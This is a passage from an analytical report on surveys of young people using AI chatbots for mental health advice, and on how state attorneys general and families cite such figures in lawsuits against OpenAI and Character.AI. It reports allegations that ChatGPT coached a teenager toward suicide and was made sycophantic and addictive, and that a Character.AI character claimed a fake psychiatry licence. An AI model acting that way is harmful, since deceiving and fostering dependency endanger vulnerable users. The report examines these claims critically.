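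The ratings may also not reflect how users fare over time. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, which reports on the survey with Surgo Health, found that short-term relief was common but did not consistently lead to good experiences over time. Users' experiences also differ widely. In Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, a poll of people aged 16 and over, 20% of users said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis, but 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said chatbot use had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

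The case for chatbots is that the alternative is often no help. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* quotes an interviewee who calls it "reasonable to turn to chatbots" when people can't get ordinary health care, though she worries about the barriers that drive people to them. According to Youth Endowment Fund's *Mental health and experiences of violence* (2025), 53% of teenagers in England and Wales with a diagnosed condition were getting no support, and about half of those were on a waiting list. For someone facing months of waiting, it is fairer to compare a chatbot with no help than with an average therapist.

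Bernaerts and colleagues describe a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained in techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. Over four weeks, it reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. Reviews of AI mental health chatbots in general have reached mixed conclusions. Therabot was built for treatment and tested under supervision, whereas most young people use ChatGPT or similar chatbots.

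The survey evidence on people without other help is less encouraging. The Jed Foundation and Surgo Health found that neutral or negative experiences were more common when AI replaced care than when it was part of a wider system of support. That may be because people without care were worse off to begin with. The finding is still a reason for caution about the argument that chatbots are "better than nothing", which concerns people without other help. A trial comparing ordinary chatbots with a waiting list among teenagers would test that argument much better than another satisfaction survey.

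## How the figures are used in debates over teen safety and in lawsuits

Families were suing chatbot companies before the letter appeared. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide earlier that year, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son in planning his death. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, they say he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, "as millions of other teens use it", and within months was confiding in it about his anxiety.

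Seven more families and individuals sued OpenAI in California on 6 November, according to TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis*. They allege that ChatGPT manipulated users into dependency and depression and, in several cases, self-harm. The letter reporting RAND's survey came out the next day, so none of these original complaints could cite it.

At least two of the November plaintiffs amended their complaints in December. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Jacob Irwin alleges that ChatGPT caused a delusional disorder that put him in psychiatric facilities for 63 days. He accuses OpenAI of cutting safety testing short and deliberately making ChatGPT addictive and sycophantic. Claims like these depend much more on OpenAI's conduct and one person's conversations than on how many other people ask chatbots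 for advice.

The political pressure also began before RAND's letter. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an article by lawyers at the firm O'Melveny, lists three steps from 2025: a letter from 44 state attorneys general to AI companies in August, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots and children in September, and a Senate bill in October to ban AI companions for minors. In December, 42 attorneys general demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Most of this concerns what chatbots write to children, and RAND's letter has no data on that. The lawyers cite only one survey, by Common Sense Media.

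### Two RAND studies that are easy to confuse

RAND's test of how chatbots answer questions about suicide appeared the day the Raines sued, and Fortune (2025) reported the two together. "We need some guardrails," McBain told reporters. The day before, he had published an opinion piece in the New York Times, "Teens Are Using Chatbots as Therapists. That's Alarming."

The test and the letter share a lead author and a funder, and McBain discusses both in his podcast interview with RAND. But researchers surveyed young people for the letter and questioned chatbots for the test, so neither study examined the replies that young people received. Combining the findings could produce a claim such as "RAND found that one in eight teenagers get unsafe answers about suicide", which neither study supports.

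### What McBain wants done

In the podcast, McBain says that "about one in eight kids" use chatbots for mental health advice. He then gives the higher rate for young adults, but "kids" is still wrong, because the letter's figures imply about one in 13 for minors. The headlines in Psychiatric News Alert, MindSite News and PsyPost, which referred to "youth" or "adolescents and young adults", were more accurate. McBain also refers to "the 90% of teens that responded" and found the advice helpful. The 90% is a share of the 112 respondents who used chatbots for advice, and 32 of them were adults.

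His main argument, though, would be about as strong with four million users as with six million. He says that millions of young people already ask chatbots for advice and that nobody knows whether it improves depression or anxiety. He calls this "a huge deficit" and suggests that policymakers could hold companies accountable if they don't show how well their chatbots perform.

He makes four proposals:

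- A scientific body should set public benchmarks for chatbots. Governments should audit companies against them regularly and penalise those that fail and don't improve.
- Staff should step in when a user is in crisis. On a dating app, the recipient of an abusive message can report it, but a chatbot conversation has no second person, so software would have to flag the danger and pass the case to an employee.
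- Companies should estimate or verify users' ages and limit what minors can see or how long they can chat.
- Companies that advertise a product for mental health should have to run clinical trials, much as makers of medical devices do.

The survey is more relevant to some of these proposals than to others. Age checks would not cover young adults, who were about half of the users even in the repeat survey. Trials for mental health products would not cover ordinary use of ChatGPT, Gemini or My AI, which the survey gave as its three examples. Benchmarks and crisis review would reach both groups, but the case for them rests more on tests of chatbots' replies than on the number of users.

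McBain has similar doubts about state laws. He thinks Illinois's ban on AI making therapeutic decisions will do little for a teenager at home telling ChatGPT about a fight at school. California requires companion chatbots to refer users who mention self-harm to a crisis line, but McBain says it is unclear whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini count as companions. If they don't, the law does not cover much of the use that the survey measured.

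He doesn't want young people to stop using chatbots. People who can't get care "shouldn't be shy" about talking to AI, he says, as long as it complements professionals and friends rather than replacing them. He would also like schools to teach pupils when chatbots are useful and when they are not. Parents and doctors can act on the surveys without waiting for a law, by asking young people whether they use chatbots for mental health advice. In the repeat survey, most users had told nobody, so adults who wait for a child to bring it up may never find out.

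### Campaigners and companies count different things

Common Sense Media takes a stricter position than McBain and recommends that nobody under 18 use AI for companionship. A week after the letter appeared, the group published a risk assessment that called mental health support "one of the most common—and dangerous—ways teens use AI". The letter can't support either claim, because the survey didn't ask about other uses of AI or measure harm.

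The same behaviour looks rare in analyses of chatbot conversations. Bernaerts and colleagues describe a study of about a million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and July 2025, of which 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that users sought personal guidance in about 6% of a million conversations in spring 2026, and only some of those were about health or relationships.

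These percentages don't contradict the letter's 13.1%, because they are shares of conversations and the letter's is a share of people. A student who has 99 conversations with ChatGPT about homework and one about a break-up would count fully in the letter's figure, but only one of those 100 conversations would count in the others. A
company that wants the issue to look small can therefore quote the share of conversations, while the share of people suits a campaigner who wants it to look large. The number of people seems the better starting point for judging safety, because a single bad conversation can do harm.

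### Survey evidence in the states' complaints

Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, on 8 January 2026. It was the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Pennsylvania sued the same company on 1 May, and Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. The public versions of the three complaints don't cite the letter or the repeat survey, though Kentucky blacked out parts of its complaint. The repeat survey came out the day Florida sued, probably too late for Florida to use, but the letter had been out for almost seven months.

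Kentucky came closest to citing RAND's survey. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Character.AI encourages suicide and self-injury and exposes minors to sexual content. It cites McBain's opinion piece and other press articles to show that minors turn to chatbots for mental health advice. The state's lawyers last opened these articles and the surveys they cite on 5 November 2025, two days before RAND's letter on the survey appeared, so they had probably drafted that part already. The letter would have told them little about Character.AI anyway, because it has no results for individual chatbots.

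Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI uses no survey. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes a conversation in which a state investigator told a Character.AI character, described as a "Doctor of psychiatry", that he felt sad and empty. The character claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid number. The state accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence, and the law it relies on doesn't require it to show that anyone was injured, so one conversation may be enough to prove its case.

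Florida relied most on research. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and creating a public nuisance, among other things. The table shows some of the figures in the Florida and Kentucky complaints and what they measure.

| State | Figure in the complaint | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kentucky | 12% of teens use AI companions for emotional or mental health support | Answers from 1,060 teenagers in NORC's survey for Common Sense Media |
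| Kentucky | More than a third of teens choose AI companions over humans for serious conversations | The same survey; Florida gives 33%, and only of teenage users |
| Florida | 72% of teens have used AI for companionship | The same survey; using it once was enough |
| Florida | 20% of preteens use AI chatbots | Use for any purpose, from a different study in JAMA Network Open |
| Florida | 13% of teenage users were exposed to suicidal messages | Teenagers' own reports, in a Florida Atlantic University study |
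| Florida | About half of users have used AI for "psychological support" | Answers from people with an ongoing psychological condition |

If 72% of teenagers have used AI companions and 33% of those users have taken a serious matter to AI instead of a person, then about 24% of all teenagers have done so, well short of Kentucky's "more than one third". Florida quotes the 72% figure for companionship but omits the same survey's 12% for mental health support, which is the closest to what McBain's team measured.

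The worst error is in paragraph 105. Florida alleges that ChatGPT imitates human empathy to take the place of friends, and states that "because of these features" about half of users have sought psychological support from AI in the past year. Its source is a study by Rousmaniere and colleagues. Bernaerts and colleagues report that everyone in that study had an ongoing psychological condition, so the result doesn't apply to users in general. They also describe a survey of US adults in general, in which 24% had used such AI for mental health support. The share of people who sought support also doesn't establish that ChatGPT's design was the reason.

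Florida also quotes Andrew Clark's test of ten chatbots selectively. It reports that 90% supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month, 40% supported dropping out of school, and 30% supported each of two other bad ideas. Those percentages amount to 19 endorsements, which is all that Clark counted, so no chatbot can have endorsed the other two ideas he tested. Florida leaves out those two ideas and the overall endorsement rate.

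It also alleges that "every investigation" into teenagers' use of ChatGPT has found that the chatbot acts like a friend and then betrays them. That claim is too strong, because most young users in the letter's survey called chatbots' advice helpful, and in RAND's test ChatGPT never directly answered the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous.

A bad statistic does not make Florida's case weak overall, because the case also relies on individual deaths, quoted conversations and former employees' accounts of rushed safety testing. Early in a lawsuit, judges generally assume that the facts alleged in a complaint are true. OpenAI's experts could challenge the numbers later.

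### What the letter could prove in court

The letter would be most useful as evidence about foreseeability. A company can be negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against harm it should have foreseen, and Florida alleges that the harm from ChatGPT was foreseeable. After November 2025, a chatbot company could hardly claim to be surprised that distressed young people ask chatbots for advice, because a leading medical journal had published a national estimate of how many do. The letter is much less useful for earlier events. The Raines would need to show what OpenAI knew or should have known before their son died, when the survey's results were not yet public. OpenAI's internal records would be better evidence of that.

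The letter could also show how many people might be at risk if a chatbot gives bad advice, which could matter for a public nuisance claim or for a court deciding how broad an order to make. But it can't give a count for one state. Kentucky has a little over 1% of the US population, so on average only one or two of the 112 users would live there. Kentucky obtained confidential documents from Character Technologies during its investigation, and a company's own user records should be far more precise than any estimate from the letter.

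A high rate of use can't show that a product is defective. Florida argues that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, that its risks outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have chosen a safer design. The first argument depends partly on whether asking a chatbot for advice is a foreseeable use, and RAND's letter could help to show that it is. Judging whether the chatbot behaves safely when used that way would require conversation records, tests and testimony from engineers.

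The survey offers even less evidence about causation, because it didn't follow anyone over time or ask whether they got better or worse. Even if it had, a court would still need to know what happened to the particular person in the case. Without data on outcomes, nobody can work out how many of the 5.4 million users were harmed. The Florida Atlantic University study comes closer to measuring harm because it asked teenagers about bad experiences, but a teenager who saw a suicidal message was not necessarily injured by it.

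The letter could also help the defence. Florida says an unfair practice must cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers. A company could answer that 92.7% of young users found chatbots' advice helpful. This is evidence that users see a benefit, though OpenAI couldn't present it as a rating of ChatGPT in particular.

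The satisfaction figure is very weak evidence that serious harm is rare. If one user in 1,000 were seriously harmed, a random sample of 112 users would have about a 90% chance of including none of them, and the satisfaction figure would be just as high. Among 5.4 million users, the same rate would mean 5,400 people seriously harmed.
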